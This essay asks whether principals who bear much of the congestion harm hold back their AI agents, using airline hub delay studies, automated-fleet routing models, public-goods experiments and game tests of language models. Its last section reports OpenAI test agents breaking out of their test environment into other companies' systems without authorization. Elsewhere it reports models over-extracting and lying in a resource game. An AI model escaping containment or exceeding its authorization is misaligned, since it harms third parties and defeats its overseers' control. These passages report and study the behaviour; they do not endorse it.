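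The companies' combined loss grows throughout. At the start, 60 aggressive agents leave the companies €480 a day worse off than they would be under full cooperation. By the seventh period, there are about 81 aggressive agents and the loss is €647 a day. Once the largest company also gives up its restraint, the loss reaches €800 a day, the same as if no company had ever held back.

A company that looked ahead might give up restraint much sooner. The earlier figures left out what a customer is worth in ordinary business. After one period of restraint, the company has 36 cooperative agents and loses €230 a day to congestion. With 40 aggressive agents, it would have lost €320 a day after counting its gains from aggression. Restraint therefore saves it about €90 a day, but it has lost four customers. If each was worth more than about €22 a day, the company would already have done better by being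 aggressive and keeping them. After seven periods, that threshold falls to about €8 a day.

Restraint erodes fastest when customers scatter among many small principals, none of whom comes near the threshold. If the customers all moved to one of the companies with 15 agents instead, that company would have 22.6 per cent of the agents after two periods and would itself prefer restraint. It might then start to lose customers for the same reason.

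### What could protect a restrained principal?

Switching costs would slow the loss of customers to aggressive agents. An assistant that has learned a user's habits and holds her passwords and payment details is inconvenient to replace. But if an aggressive agent is worth an extra €2 a day to her and switching takes effort she values at €50, she recovers that in 25 days. Switching costs reliably protect restraint only where the advantage of aggression is small or the customer does not expect it to last.

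Some customers may prefer a restrained agent. The conditional cooperators in Ao and Wu's model accepted lower earnings for the sake of mutual cooperation, and a business might pay more for an agent that is unlikely to get it sued or banned. This preference protects the principal's share only if customers can tell which agents are restrained and enough of them value restraint more than the money it costs them. Customers who don't will still leave, so the principal could keep some loyal customers but have too small a share for self-interest to keep it cooperative.

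The power to exclude aggressive agents would deal with both problems, because it would keep others from taking up the room that a large principal's restraint leaves and remove the advantage that draws customers away. Van Dender points out that airlines share runways but often control their own gates. An airline bears all the delay it causes at a gate only it can use, so it takes all of that delay into account.

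Travel suppliers already restrict partners that search too much. Filip Filipov, chief executive of the aviation data company OAG, told PhocusWire that every search costs money, and warned that answering the searches for a $100 ticket could one day cost $200. *The look-to-book multiplier* (2026), a blog post by someone from the industry, describes how one supplier tracked each partner's searches per booking. When a partner passed a million, the supplier set limits, charged penalties or sometimes disconnected it. This is one person's recollection, but it shows that exclusion is possible when every user needs an account.

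Exclusion is much harder on the open web. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory notes that crawlers often disguise their identity and send requests from large blocks of addresses. Websites have responded with more barriers, and MIT Media Lab's *AI crawler wars threaten to make the web more closed for everyone* warns that logins, paywalls and access tolls will also hinder harmless uses, such as research by academics and journalists. A large principal that only uses a site has to persuade the site's owner to impose such barriers, and the owner may see that principal's own agents as part of the problem.

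## Do large operators limit the congestion they cause themselves?

In June 2007, airlines scheduled an average of 62 departures from Newark airport between 8 and 9 a.m. An average of 43 left within the hour, and the most on any day was 48. Continental Airlines had scheduled 79 per cent of these flights, according to Molnar's *Congesting the commons* (2013), so most of the flights it delayed were its own. An airline in that position has a strong reason to schedule fewer flights at busy times. Economists have disagreed since the 1990s about whether dominant airlines do so.

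Their dispute is the closest thing to a field test of the size argument. At most American airports, planes queue for the runway in the order they are ready, and landing fees depend on a plane's weight rather than the time of day. Only a few airports cap the number of flights. An extra flight delays both the airline's own planes and its competitors', so an airline's exposure share is roughly its share of flights.

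### Delays at airports with a dominant airline

If airlines take account of the delays they cause themselves, delays should be shorter at an airport that one airline dominates than at a similar one shared by many. Brueckner (2002), in *Airport Congestion When Carriers Have Market Power*, set out the theory and found shorter delays at more concentrated airports, other things equal. He called the evidence rudimentary, and a much larger study soon followed.

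Mayer and Sinai (2003), in *Network Effects, Congestion Externalities, and Air Traffic Delays*, examined 66.4 million American flights between 1988 and 2000. Airlines can hide delays by publishing longer flight times, so they compared each flight's travel time with the shortest travel time on the same route in the same month. The average flight took about 30 minutes longer than the shortest. They measured concentration at each airport by adding up the squares of the airlines' shares of flights, the same sum that came to 0.235 for the booking site with six companies. A typical airport scored 0.40, and Cincinnati, a Delta hub, scored 0.91 in November 2000.

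They then estimated how travel time varied with concentration, allowing for the size of any hub, local population and income, the season and the airline. One estimate uses both differences between airports and changes over time. Another compares each airport only with itself as airlines merged, expanded or left, which removes the effect of lasting differences between airports, such as the number of runways. The table shows the effect on flights leaving the airport, in minutes.

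| Difference at the departure airport | Across airports and years | Within each airport over time |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration higher by 0.20 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Concentration of 1 (a single airline) instead of 0.40 | −3.8 | −0.8 |
| Hub with at least 71 destinations instead of no hub | +7.2 | +4.1 |

Concentration shortens delays, as the size argument predicts, but replacing a typical mix of airlines with a single one saves only one to four minutes. Wind and weather probably account for much of the 30 minutes, so the saving is a larger share of the delay airlines could avoid than of the total. The caps at four airports may also hide part of the effect, because those airports had many airlines and would have been more congested without the caps. When Mayer and Sinai left those airports out of a similar within-airport comparison, the saving rose from 1.1–1.6 minutes to 1.9–2.3 minutes.

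Like Olson's firm that restricts its output, a dominant airline might also run fewer flights because it can charge more when seats are scarce. Brueckner and Van Dender point out that in many earlier models of airports, cutting flights both raises fares and relieves congestion. Shorter delays at concentrated airports are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that a dominant airline cuts flights to reduce congestion, because it may have wanted only the higher fares.

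### Schedules with too many flights at once

Joseph Daniel (1995) studied the timing of a week of flights at Minneapolis–St. Paul, where Northwest Airlines had its hub. He simulated the runway queues and the schedules airlines would choose. If Northwest had taken into account the delays its flights caused one another, it would have spread the flights out. The real schedule had sharper peaks, and a model in which every airline ignored the congestion it caused fitted the data better.

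Northwest was large enough to notice the congestion it caused itself. Mayer and Sinai give the airport's concentration as 0.60 in November 1988, so the largest airline had between 60 and 77 per cent of the flights in their data. Daniel's explanation was that small airlines, the fringe described in the previous section, would fill any gap Northwest left. If he is right, Northwest understood the situation but saw no point in holding back.

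Daniel and Harback (2008), in *(When) Do hub airlines internalize their self-imposed congestion delays?*, extended the method to 27 major American airports. They estimated landing and take-off delays for every minute of peak travel days. For each flight, they separated its own delay from the delay it caused to its airline's other flights and to other airlines. They then tested whether dominant airlines scheduled flights as if they cared about delaying their own planes. According to Silva and colleagues, the queues at most of the hubs looked more like those expected when a large airline schedules its flights and smaller airlines fill every gap it leaves. Because the test compares how well the models fit, it doesn't give a figure in minutes to compare with Mayer and Sinai's.

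### Why the studies can disagree

Hub airlines have a good reason to bunch their flights. An airline that connects its hub to 50 cities creates 100 new connecting routes by adding one more, because passengers can travel between the new city and each of the others in both directions. But passengers dislike long waits between flights. So the airline brings many planes in at about the same time and sends them out soon after, even though this creates a queue.

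Suppose bunching a hub's morning flights causes €20,000 of delay and brings in €30,000 from connecting passengers. An airline that owned every plane at the airport would bear all of that delay and still bunch the flights. This schedule isn't aggressive in the sense used for AI agents, because the gain is larger than the total harm. Sharp peaks are therefore poor evidence that an airline ignores its own delays, unless the researcher has correctly measured the value of the connections.

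Mayer and Sinai found that hub airlines bear most of the delay from this bunching. At the largest hubs, the hub airline's departing flights took 5.6 minutes longer than other airlines' flights from the same airport, and its arriving flights took 2.8 minutes longer. The other airlines spread their flights fairly evenly through the day, with a very slight tendency to avoid the hub's peaks. This counts against Daniel's explanation, which depends on small airlines wanting to fly at those times. The evidence is not decisive, since they may avoid the peaks only because the hub airline has filled them.

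Molnar makes the related criticism that Daniel's method assumes all departures within a given period share one ideal departure time, whatever their destination or airline. A hub airline that schedules flights in the peak to allow connections may then look as if it is crowding the peak for strategic reasons.

Comparing delays across airports can also miss excessive peaks, because an airline can run a moderate number of flights and still schedule them too close together. In that case, Mayer and Sinai's finding of shorter delays and Daniel's finding of excessive peaks would both be right. Another possible explanation is that airlines count only part of the delay they cause to their own flights, as Brueckner and Van Dender predict when the fringe offers a somewhat different service. That would produce a modest effect like Mayer and Sinai's, while a test that allows airlines to count only all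 of this delay or none of it might well favour none.

Ater (2010) also studied timing, but compared hubs with one another rather than with a model. In busy periods, when many flights arrive or depart together, a larger share of flights for the hub airline went with longer periods, more widely spaced flights and shorter delays. This is the most direct response to Daniel, since it suggests that airlines spread out their flights more when they bear more of the delay they cause. But a busy period with fewer competitors may also be less crowded simply because fewer airlines want to use it. The published version, *Internalization of congestion at US hub airports*, suggests that measures against congestion might achieve little at hubs that one airline dominates.

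### When congestion keeps competitors away

Molnar considers the possibility that large airlines sometimes want delay at their hubs, because a crowded runway makes a hub less attractive to competitors. A newcomer flying in at 8 a.m. has to wait in the same queue as the hub airline.

Molnar tests this using weather, which reduces runway capacity at different times of day depending on the place and season. An extra flight causes more delay when capacity is low, so an airline concerned only with avoiding delay would schedule fewer flights when bad weather is likely. Airlines did this at the outlying airports on their networks, but at their own hubs they scheduled more flights at those times, even after accounting for connections and passengers' preferred travel times. The effect was stronger at times that were more valuable to competitors. Molnar infers that the hub airlines gained more from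 keeping competitors out than they lost from the delay. This is a working paper, and Molnar infers the motive from the schedules, but the method accounts for connections more carefully than Daniel's does.

If Molnar is right, a principal's size can weaken its restraint by raising the gain *g*. Suppose an extra flight at the peak earns an airline €1,000 and causes delays costing €2,000. The threshold share is 50 per cent, so an airline with 79 per cent of the flights does not add it. If the flight also deters a competitor, which is worth €800 to the airline, the gain rises to €1,800 and the threshold to 90 per cent. The airline now adds the flight, although it bears €1,580 of the delay costs.

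Molnar also describes a case in which competitors did undo a cutback. Regulators lifted the cap on flights at Chicago O'Hare in 2002, and traffic and delays grew from 2004. The Federal Aviation Administration tried to arrange voluntary cuts by United and American, the two airlines with hubs there, but new entrants undermined the cuts. The agency brought back the cap in August 2006. The episode shows that new entrants can fill gaps at a real airport, though United and American were responding to a regulator, so we can't tell from it what they would have done by themselves.

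### Where the dispute stands

Bilotkach and Lakew (2019) call the question "empirically unresolved", but think the evidence on balance suggests that dominant airlines take account of their own delays. Silva and colleagues list a 2010 study by Santos and Robin as support for this view. According to *Slot Controls Don't Reduce Flight Delays*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, Alexander Luttmann found that caps on flights do not reduce delays at congested airports, and suggests that the large airlines there were already limiting their flights.

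Bilotkach and Lakew's verdict seems fair if the claim is only that dominance shortens delays somewhat, but there is less support for a large effect. Even an airline that counted all the delay to its own planes would still ignore the delay to other airlines' planes. Morrison and Winston (2007), in *Another Look at Airport Congestion Pricing*, assumed without testing it that each airline counts all of its own delay. They calculated that airlines at 74 American airports in 2005 would then take into account, on average, 33.1 per cent of the delay they caused. Charging them for the rest would have been worth $2.7 billion a year.

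The answer matters to a regulator setting congestion charges. In *Airport Congestion Management* (2009), Brueckner uses the example of Atlanta, where Delta ran more than 70 per cent of the flights and AirTran around 10 per cent. If each airline already takes its own delays into account, Delta should pay for 30 per cent of the damage from an extra flight and AirTran for 90 per cent. If neither does, each should pay for all of it. In *Pricing the major US hub airports* (2009), Daniel and Harback warn that charging the full amount to airlines that already account for their own delays would be a costly mistake. Morrison and Winston found little difference between the benefits of the two kinds of charge, mainly because airlines bear little of the delay themselves.

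### One operator, thousands of cars

A company that routed thousands of automated cars would resemble a principal with many AI agents more than an airline does, because it could give every car a new instruction each morning. Two recent studies examine how such a fleet would affect traffic, using mathematics and small numerical examples rather than data from real fleets.

*Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) assumes that the operator wants as many customers as possible. In the model, everyone travels between the same two places along parallel roads. Each day, commuters either drive or hand their cars over to the operator, choosing whichever seems quicker after allowing for how much they like being driven.

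In one of their examples, if we take the unit of time as an hour, road A takes 60 minutes when empty and 12 more for every tenth of the commuters who use it. Road B takes 120 minutes when empty and 6 more for every tenth. When drivers choose for themselves, two-thirds take A, and both roads take 140 minutes. An even split would lower the average to 135 minutes, with 120 on A and 150 on B. But if the operator routed all the cars this way, the passengers on B could save half an hour by driving themselves along A.

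If commuters are indifferent between driving and being driven, a fleet operator with a fixed plan can keep them all only by reproducing the choices selfish drivers would have made. The roads are then as congested as they would be without the operator. Although it runs every car and its passengers suffer all of the delay, it can't reduce congestion without losing passengers, because anyone who leaves the fleet can use the road space that the others give up.

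The operator has more freedom when some passengers mind travel time less. Suppose half the commuters would rather be driven for an hour than drive for 48 minutes. The operator can always send them along B, where 150 minutes as a passenger feels like 120 minutes of driving or less, and send the others along A. Nobody has a reason to leave, and the average trip takes 135 minutes.

Commuters who dislike automated cars are harder to recruit. In another of the paper's examples, both roads take 60 minutes when empty and 6 more for every tenth of the commuters. For a tenth of the commuters, each minute in an automated car feels like 1.3 minutes of driving, while for the rest it feels like 0.7. If the operator divides the traffic evenly, each road takes 90 minutes and the tenth who dislike automated cars prefer to drive themselves.

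The operator can win over reluctant passengers by creating a traffic jam. Each morning it picks one road at random and sends 90 per cent of the cars along it, but it always sends the reluctant passengers along the clear road.

| Commuters | Road they get | Minutes in the fleet | Minutes it feels like | Minutes they expect if they drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen (90%) | Crowded | 114 | 80 | 90 |
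| Reluctant (10%) | Clear | 66 | 86 | 90 |

A driver cannot tell in advance which road will be clear, so faces an even chance of 66 or 114 minutes. Everybody therefore joins the fleet, although the average trip now takes 109 minutes instead of 90. Like the hub airlines in Molnar's account, the operator gains from congestion because it makes the alternative worse. An operator with a large exposure share does not limit congestion if it judges its success by market share instead of by its passengers' time.

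The tactic depends on some strong assumptions. The operator has to know how each person feels about automated cars, and drivers must not find out which road is crowded before they set off, so a live traffic map would probably make it fail. Jamróz and colleagues also note that it costs the operator more than an even split would, so a company concerned mainly with its running costs would have less reason to try it.

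*Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) models altruistic automated cars, which choose routes to minimize everyone's total travel time, alongside human drivers, who minimize only their own. Let *t* be the travel time on a road, *f* the number of cars on it and *t*′ the time that one more car adds for each of them. Human drivers compare roads by *t* alone, while altruistic cars use *t* + *ft*′, which includes the delay they cause to others.

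Yi and Wei prove that the equilibria are the same whether the altruistic cars choose their own routes or a central controller chooses for all of them, provided that each extra car adds at least as much delay as the one before. But they assume that the controller also wants to minimize everyone's travel time, so the result doesn't show that running many cars would give a company a reason to do so. A company that cared only about its own passengers would replace *f* with the number of its own cars on the road, just as an airline in Brueckner and Van Dender's model counts only its own flights. How much of the delay the company took into account would then depend again on its share of the traffic.

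Altruistic cars can also increase total travel time, depending on the network. They never do so where every route passes through the same junctions in the same order. But on a different network of six roads, Yi and Wei found that total travel time rose as the altruistic share grew from zero to about 5 per cent. The altruistic cars took a slow direct road to relieve the others, which would have helped if the human drivers had kept to their routes. Instead, the human drivers changed routes in response, and any time the others gained was less than the time the altruistic cars lost.

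### How similar are runways and websites?

Airlines take 6 to 18 months to adjust their routes and timetables, according to Molnar, but a company can change its AI agents' settings in minutes. If small airlines could undo the cutbacks at O'Hare, small principals could undo a large one's restraint on a booking site much faster. Daniel's pessimism may therefore apply more to software agents than to airlines. On the other hand, a large company loses little by trying restraint for a day, and can reverse it if others use the capacity it frees.

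Airlines also publish their timetables, so an airline that leaves a gap at 8 a.m. can see who fills it, and two airlines that both hold back can each check that the other still does. Companies on a booking site cannot check on each other like this, so an informal understanding between medium-sized ones would be harder to keep.

Bunched requests from AI agents would also be hard to interpret, as bunched flights are. A retailer might have hundreds of agents check competitors' prices at 6 a.m. so that other agents can set its own prices before the shops open. The burst of requests would slow the competitors' sites for the retailer too, and an observer could not easily tell whether it had ignored the delay or accepted it to get the prices in time. To find out whether large principals restrain their agents, researchers would need to compare principals of different sizes that use their agents for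 similar work, much as Ater compared hubs.

They would also need a site without fixed quotas. Brueckner notes that where regulators cap the number of flights, an airline's decisions no longer affect congestion at the airport, so it makes no difference whether the airline takes its own delays into account. The same would be true of a booking site that gave each user a fixed number of requests, if users always used them all.

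## How do people and AI models behave when one member of a group is privileged?

An airline that operates most of the flights at an airport also has a hub to run, connecting passengers to serve and competitors to keep out, so it is hard to tell whether its share of flights or one of these other factors explains its schedule. In a laboratory, experimenters can give one person a larger stake in a common good and keep everything else the same.

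Researchers usually study this with a *public-goods game*. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common pot. A token kept is worth 1 to its owner. Each token in the pot pays every player, whoever contributed it, and the amount a player receives per token is that player's *marginal return*. If three players each have a marginal return of 0.5, a contributed token is worth 1.5 to the group but leaves its contributor half a token worse off. Keeping everything is therefore the dominant choice, although all three would do better if they all contributed. A player with a marginal return above 1 gains by contributing, no matter what the others do, which makes the group privileged in Olson's sense.

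Keeping a token corresponds to running an aggressive agent. If each contributed token returns 0.5 to each of three players, a player who keeps one gains 1 (*g*) and the group loses 1.5 (*h*). The threshold share is therefore two-thirds, but each player bears only a third of the loss. If one player's return rises to 1.5, *h* rises to 2.5 and the threshold falls to 40 per cent. That player then bears 60 per cent of the loss, and the other two bear 20 per cent each.

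### One player with more at stake

*Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups* (Reuben and Riedl, 2008) compared these two kinds of group. At a University of Amsterdam laboratory, 81 people played in fixed groups of three for ten periods, and each received 20 new tokens per period. In normal groups, every player had a return of 0.5. In privileged groups, one player chosen at random had a return of 1.5 throughout, and everyone knew it. In some groups of each kind, players could also punish each other after seeing the contributions, by spending one token to take three from someone else. The table shows averages per period, in tokens.

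| | Normal, no punishment | Privileged, no punishment | Normal, punishment | Privileged, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's contribution (of 60) | 12.63 | 26.04 | 47.19 | 37.08 |
| Privileged player's contribution (of 20) | – | 17.03 | – | 18.43 |
| Each other player's contribution (of 20) | 4.21 | 4.50 | 15.73 | 9.32 |
| Privileged player's earnings | – | 42.01 | – | 52.38 |
| Each other player's earnings | 22.10 | 28.51 | 23.67 | 24.18 |

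The results without punishment were what Olson would have expected. Privileged groups contributed about twice as much as normal groups (p = 0.001), and nearly all of the difference came from the privileged players themselves. The other members gave about as little as people in normal groups, and gave less as the game went on. In the last period, privileged groups contributed 20.37 tokens on average, about what they would have given if the privileged player had contributed everything and the others nothing. The others still benefited, earning about six tokens a period more than members of normal groups.

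The privileged players kept about three tokens a period, losing half a token on each. He would not have expected them to keep any. Reuben and Riedl found that privileged players gave less after the other two had given little in the previous period, and conclude that they were retaliating. Their contributions went back up in the last period, when they could no longer influence the others, which supports this reading.

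In earlier examples, a large principal's threat to abandon restraint was considered empty because carrying it out would hurt the principal most. These players carried out a mild version of the threat anyway. The others also lost half a token each, and the tactic evidently failed, because their contributions kept falling. A company might be less willing than an annoyed individual to accept a loss for such a gesture, but a manager who thought it would make rivals cooperate could make the same mistake.

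### Why punishment helped privileged groups less

Punishment raised contributions by 34.56 tokens in normal groups but only 11.04 in privileged ones. As a result, privileged groups went from contributing more than normal groups to contributing less, although with six groups of each kind the final difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). All three players contributed everything in 35.5 per cent of periods in normal groups and 6.7 per cent in privileged groups.

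The privileged players gave 18.43 of their 20 tokens, so the low total came from the other two, who gave much less than people with the same return in normal groups. The gap already existed in the first period (6.50 tokens against 12.83), before anyone had punished anyone, so part of the explanation must be what the players expected or thought fair from the start.

Reuben and Riedl also point to how people punished. In both kinds of group, players with the lower return punished those who gave less than they did. In normal groups, they punished someone less if that person gave more than the third player. In privileged groups, the largest contributor was nearly always the privileged player, but the others did not punish that player less for it and, early in the game, punished them more simply for being privileged. Privileged players punished at least as much as the others did, but their punishment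 depended little on who had given less, except that they spared people when everyone had given everything. The players they punished therefore had little reason to conclude that giving more would help. After being punished, players who had contributed nothing raised their next contribution only about half as much in privileged groups as in normal ones.

This probably reflects a disagreement about fairness. When a player with the lower return contributes a token, he loses half a token and the privileged player, who is already the richest, gains 1.5. He may feel that he owes nothing, and that the privileged player contributes out of self-interest. The privileged player sees two people free riding on her contributions. Standard models of inequality aversion predict that she would not punish them, because their contributions would only widen the gap. But she did punish them, and the others resisted.

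Punishment also eliminated what Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The privileged players earned more than they had without punishment, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.071). The other two members earned less than they had without it, and about the same as members of normal groups.

Something similar could happen if a company that restrains its own agents tries to penalize smaller rivals that don't restrain theirs. The rivals could fairly say that the company restrains its agents for its own benefit, and they might resist the penalty more than if it came from a company their own size. The experiment gives no evidence that the company would then stop restraining its agents.

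### A larger stake that nobody else gives up

Reuben and Riedl created a privileged player by raising the total return on a token from 1.5 to 2.5 without lowering anyone else's return. By contrast, when a company gains a larger share of the agents on a booking site, its exposure rises and everyone else's falls by the same total amount. To reproduce this in a group of three, an experimenter would have to keep the total return at 1.5, so a player with a return of 1.1 would leave only 0.2 for each of the other two.

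People generally contribute less when their own return is lower, so those two would probably give less than 4.50 tokens. Even if they gave nothing, a privileged player who still contributed 17 tokens would bring the group's total above the 12.63 tokens that normal groups contributed. Groups with a privileged member would probably still do better, but by less than in the experiment. A return of 1.1 is also a much weaker incentive than 1.5, so the privileged player might contribute less too.

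The experiment also understates how much a large company's restraint would help the group. The privileged player bore 60 per cent of the loss but held only a third of the tokens, whereas a company with 60 per cent of the exposure on the booking site would also run 60 per cent of the agents, so its restraint would have a far larger effect. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether a privileged member will act than of how much its action achieves. Only 14 people played that part, which is a small number for drawing general conclusions about large organizations.

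### Do others follow a member with more to gain?

A large principal's restraint would be worth more if smaller principals copied it. In the Amsterdam experiment, players contributed at the same time but saw everyone's contribution after each period. Players without punishment did not follow the privileged player's example.

An experiment in Munich tested leadership more directly, with 236 people in groups of four. Two members of each group had a return of 0.8 and two had 0.4, so they all gained by keeping their tokens and none was privileged. In some groups, one member contributed first and the others saw the amount before deciding. Average contributions were no higher when the experimenters appointed the leader, whichever return that leader had, but they declined more slowly.

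A leader with a return of 0.8 loses a fifth of a token by contributing one, and gets it back if the other three respond by contributing a total of a quarter of a token. A leader with a return of 0.4 needs them to contribute a token and a half to break even. The leaders with more to gain would have profited on average from giving more, but too few of them did so or volunteered to go first. When they did lead, followers with the lower return matched their contributions less closely than followers with the same return did. Volunteers with the lower return set better examples than appointed leaders, but the others took advantage of them, and they soon stopped volunteering.

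In theory, the hope that others will follow could lead a principal just below the threshold share to choose restraint. But it most needs to persuade those with less at stake, and these experiments suggest that they are the least likely to copy it.

### Does a larger group contribute less?

The effect of group size depends on how the marginal return changes as people join. If the experimenter doubles every contribution and divides the result equally, a player gets back 0.5 of each unit they contribute in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. If the larger group contributes less, the lower return alone may explain the difference.

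Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, separated the two by using the same returns in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 people. This is the street-lamp case, in which newcomers take nothing away from those already there. The groups of 40 and 100 contributed at least as large a share of their tokens as the smaller groups did, which counts against the idea that people cooperate less just because their group is large.

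Schelling's *k*, the size of the smallest coalition that gains from cooperating, may help explain the result. With a return of 0.3, four people who contribute one token each get back 1.2 tokens each, so *k* is four. Everyone in a group of four therefore has to contribute for the contributors to gain, while four people are enough in a group of 100, and each further contributor makes the rest better off. Each contributor would still gain by dropping out, so self-interest alone does not explain why they contributed.

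### Language models with unequal stakes

In the argument from size, the principal decides whether her agent is cooperative. But she may just tell the agent to look after her interests and leave the rest to it. It then matters whether the underlying model considers how much of the harm from aggressive behavior would fall on her.

No published experiment seems to give a language model the privileged role in a public-goods game. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) came close, with groups of three models and contributions multiplied by 1.1, 2 or 2.9. The highest multiplier returned about 0.97 to a player for each unit they contributed, just below break-even, and all three players had the same return.

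*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) contains the closest test. A model could either answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35, or give up that reward and pay a fee to uncover a danger in its partner's task. The partner followed a script, so the pair succeeded if and only if the model paid the fee. Success was worth 1 in total, and Malenfant varied the model's share. With a fee of 0.10, a model that helps gives up 0.45 (the reward plus the fee), so it gains only if its share is above 45 per cent. This is another form of the threshold share, and here the total stayed fixed while the shares changed.

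Three of the five models in this test switched to helping at close to the predicted share for each of nine fees. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was off by 1.3 percentage points on average, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra by 2.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 by 3. Sol never helped when helping would have lost it 0.05, and always helped when it would have gained 0.05. Nemotron helped in 0 of 405 decisions in the first case and 404 of 405 in the second.

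The other two, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Anthropic's Fable 5, helped more than half the time at every share. When helping lost them money, Fable still helped 97.9 per cent of the time and Opus 46.3 per cent. They understood the payoffs, since all five models could nearly always tell which choice paid better. In their written reasons, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first.

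On this evidence, a principal that bears a large share of the harm could expect any of these models to cooperate most of the time. One that bears a small share would get cooperation from Fable but not from Sol. However, the instructions told the model its share and payoffs, which an agent on a booking site would have to work out for itself. Behaviour also changed with the set-up. When Malenfant let both agents choose freely, Fable paid to help in 55.6 per cent of cases when there was no fee and never when the fee was 0.40.

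Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, warn that the framing of a task and the role it suggests can greatly change how much current models cooperate. They also note that experimenters can pay people but not models, so it is unclear what a stated payoff means to a model. This uncertainty matters less when the agent works for a principal, because the payoff is the principal's and the agent only has to pursue it.

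*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) used a different game, in which two agents' actions together set a price that affected both. One agent valued the outcome more than the other. When this gap was small, the agents acted alike, and one of them passed up the choice with the highest immediate payoff. Beyond a certain gap, both abruptly switched to selfish play. If models did this in a public-goods game, a privileged agent would contribute everything and the others, with less at stake, would stop contributing, as people in Amsterdam nearly did by the final period.

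### A model that can take everything

Some models have also had more power than the rest of their group, which is easy to confuse with having more at stake. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) had four copies of the same model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, a player earned $1 for every $3 it took, plus an amount equal to a quarter of whatever remained. The remainder then doubled, up to $120, but the pool collapsed if too little was left. Normally, a player could take at most $30 a round. In one version, a "king" moved last and could take everything the others had left.

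Across eleven models, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds fell by 34.5 per cent when one player merely moved last, by 72.7 per cent with a king, and by 87.3 per cent when the king could also lie about the size of the pool. The design follows Cox, Ostrom and Walker's experiment with people, in which unequal power also damaged cooperation.

These results do not refute the argument from size, because within a round the king bears no more of the harm than anyone else. By taking $3, it gains $1 and costs the four players $3 in total, including 75 cents of its own. Its exposure share is a quarter, below the threshold of a third, so on that round's payoff alone it does best to take everything.

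Over several rounds, though, the king has a strong reason to hold back, much like Olson's bandit who settles down. Suppose the other three take $9 each, which leaves $93. The king earns $31 once if it takes all $93, but it can earn $26 in every round if it takes $33 and leaves $60, which grows back to $120.

Most of the kings took too much anyway. When GPT-4o-mini was king, it took an average of 96 per cent of what was left, and the pool collapsed after one round, with the four players earning $42 in total. Groups of GPT-4o lasted all 12 rounds and earned $953, so even a quarter of their earnings was more than five times what all four players earned under the GPT-4o-mini king. GPT-5 kept the pool going in every run without a leader, but the pool collapsed in every run with a king. Yet when Borah asked six of the models, outside the game, to choose between taking the maximum and a sustainable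 strategy that paid more in total, they chose the sustainable strategy 92 to 96 per cent of the time.

A large stake does little to protect a principal whose agent understands that stake but does not act on it. Most of the eleven models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better. Gemini 3.1 Flash, one of the more recent models, took only 15.2 per cent of the remainder as king, and its pool survived every time.

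### Larger groups of models

The simulated users in the study by Willis and colleagues did much worse in groups of 64 than in groups of four. In the public-goods game, welfare fell from 65 to 4 per cent. But the game doubled contributions at every group size, so members of larger groups got a smaller return on what they put in, and the effect of size can't be separated from the effect of that lower return.

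Their collective-risk game is more informative. If at least half the players contribute 1 unit each, everyone receives 2 units, however many players there are. Welfare still fell, from 57 to 23 per cent, probably because a single contribution matters only if exactly one more is needed. If each of the other players has an even chance of contributing, this happens 37.5 per cent of the time in a group of four, but only about 10 per cent in a group of 64. The expected gain from contributing 1 unit is therefore 0.75 units in the small group and 0.2 in the large one.

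A large principal would have very different incentives. Suppose one firm ran 20 of the 64 agents, and each of the other 44 contributed with an even chance. The firm's 20 contributions would almost certainly decide whether the group reached 32. The firm would pay 20 units and receive 40, so it would contribute even if it had no concern for the others. It could do better still by contributing with somewhat fewer agents. In the simulations each user ran one agent, so no user was in this position.

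It is also doubtful whether models adjust to their groups as people do. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran a ten-round game with a return of 0.4 on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models. People in the same game start by giving about half their tokens and gradually give less. The models' contributions stayed level or rose, even when the instructions identified the last round. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), only one of twelve models reproduced the human decline, whereas the contributions of a simple program that gave when others did fell from 48 to 7 per cent of its tokens.

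Stubbornness of this kind would be useful in a privileged agent, because the agent would not withhold contributions out of annoyance, as the Amsterdam players did. But such an agent might also fail to respond to its principal's stake. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that models' contributions can stay the same even when the common good returns nothing. A principal that relied on such a model would get cooperation for reasons unrelated to Olson's, and could lose it by switching models. Teo cites evidence that models trained to reason at length contribute less in public-goods games, which makes them more like the self-interested players in Olson's theory.

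An experiment could test that theory by keeping a pot's total return fixed and raising one agent's share from below the threshold to above it, while the other agents respond freely. If that agent began to contribute near the threshold and the others did not contribute less in response, the result would be the first direct evidence from AI agents for the argument from size.

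## Do large AI developers, platforms and governments restrain agents on their own account?

Nobody has yet run that experiment, but in 2026 several very large principals held back AI agents or the training of new ones. If Olson's exception explains this restraint, they would have borne much of the avoided harm themselves, and they would have held back whether or not their rivals did. Company announcements are poor evidence on both points. Law, publicity, pressure from staff and conviction can also lead principals to hold back.

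### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into other companies' systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, lists the victims as Hugging Face, an AI company, and four services that OpenAI did not name. The agents exceeded their authorization, and nobody had set them to attack anyone, so they were not aggressive in the sense used so far, and the case bears on the size argument only indirectly. But OpenAI did choose how fast to train its models and how closely to watch them. Training faster with less supervision benefits the company but raises the risk of harm to others, so a company that would bear enough of that harm should slow down for its own sake.

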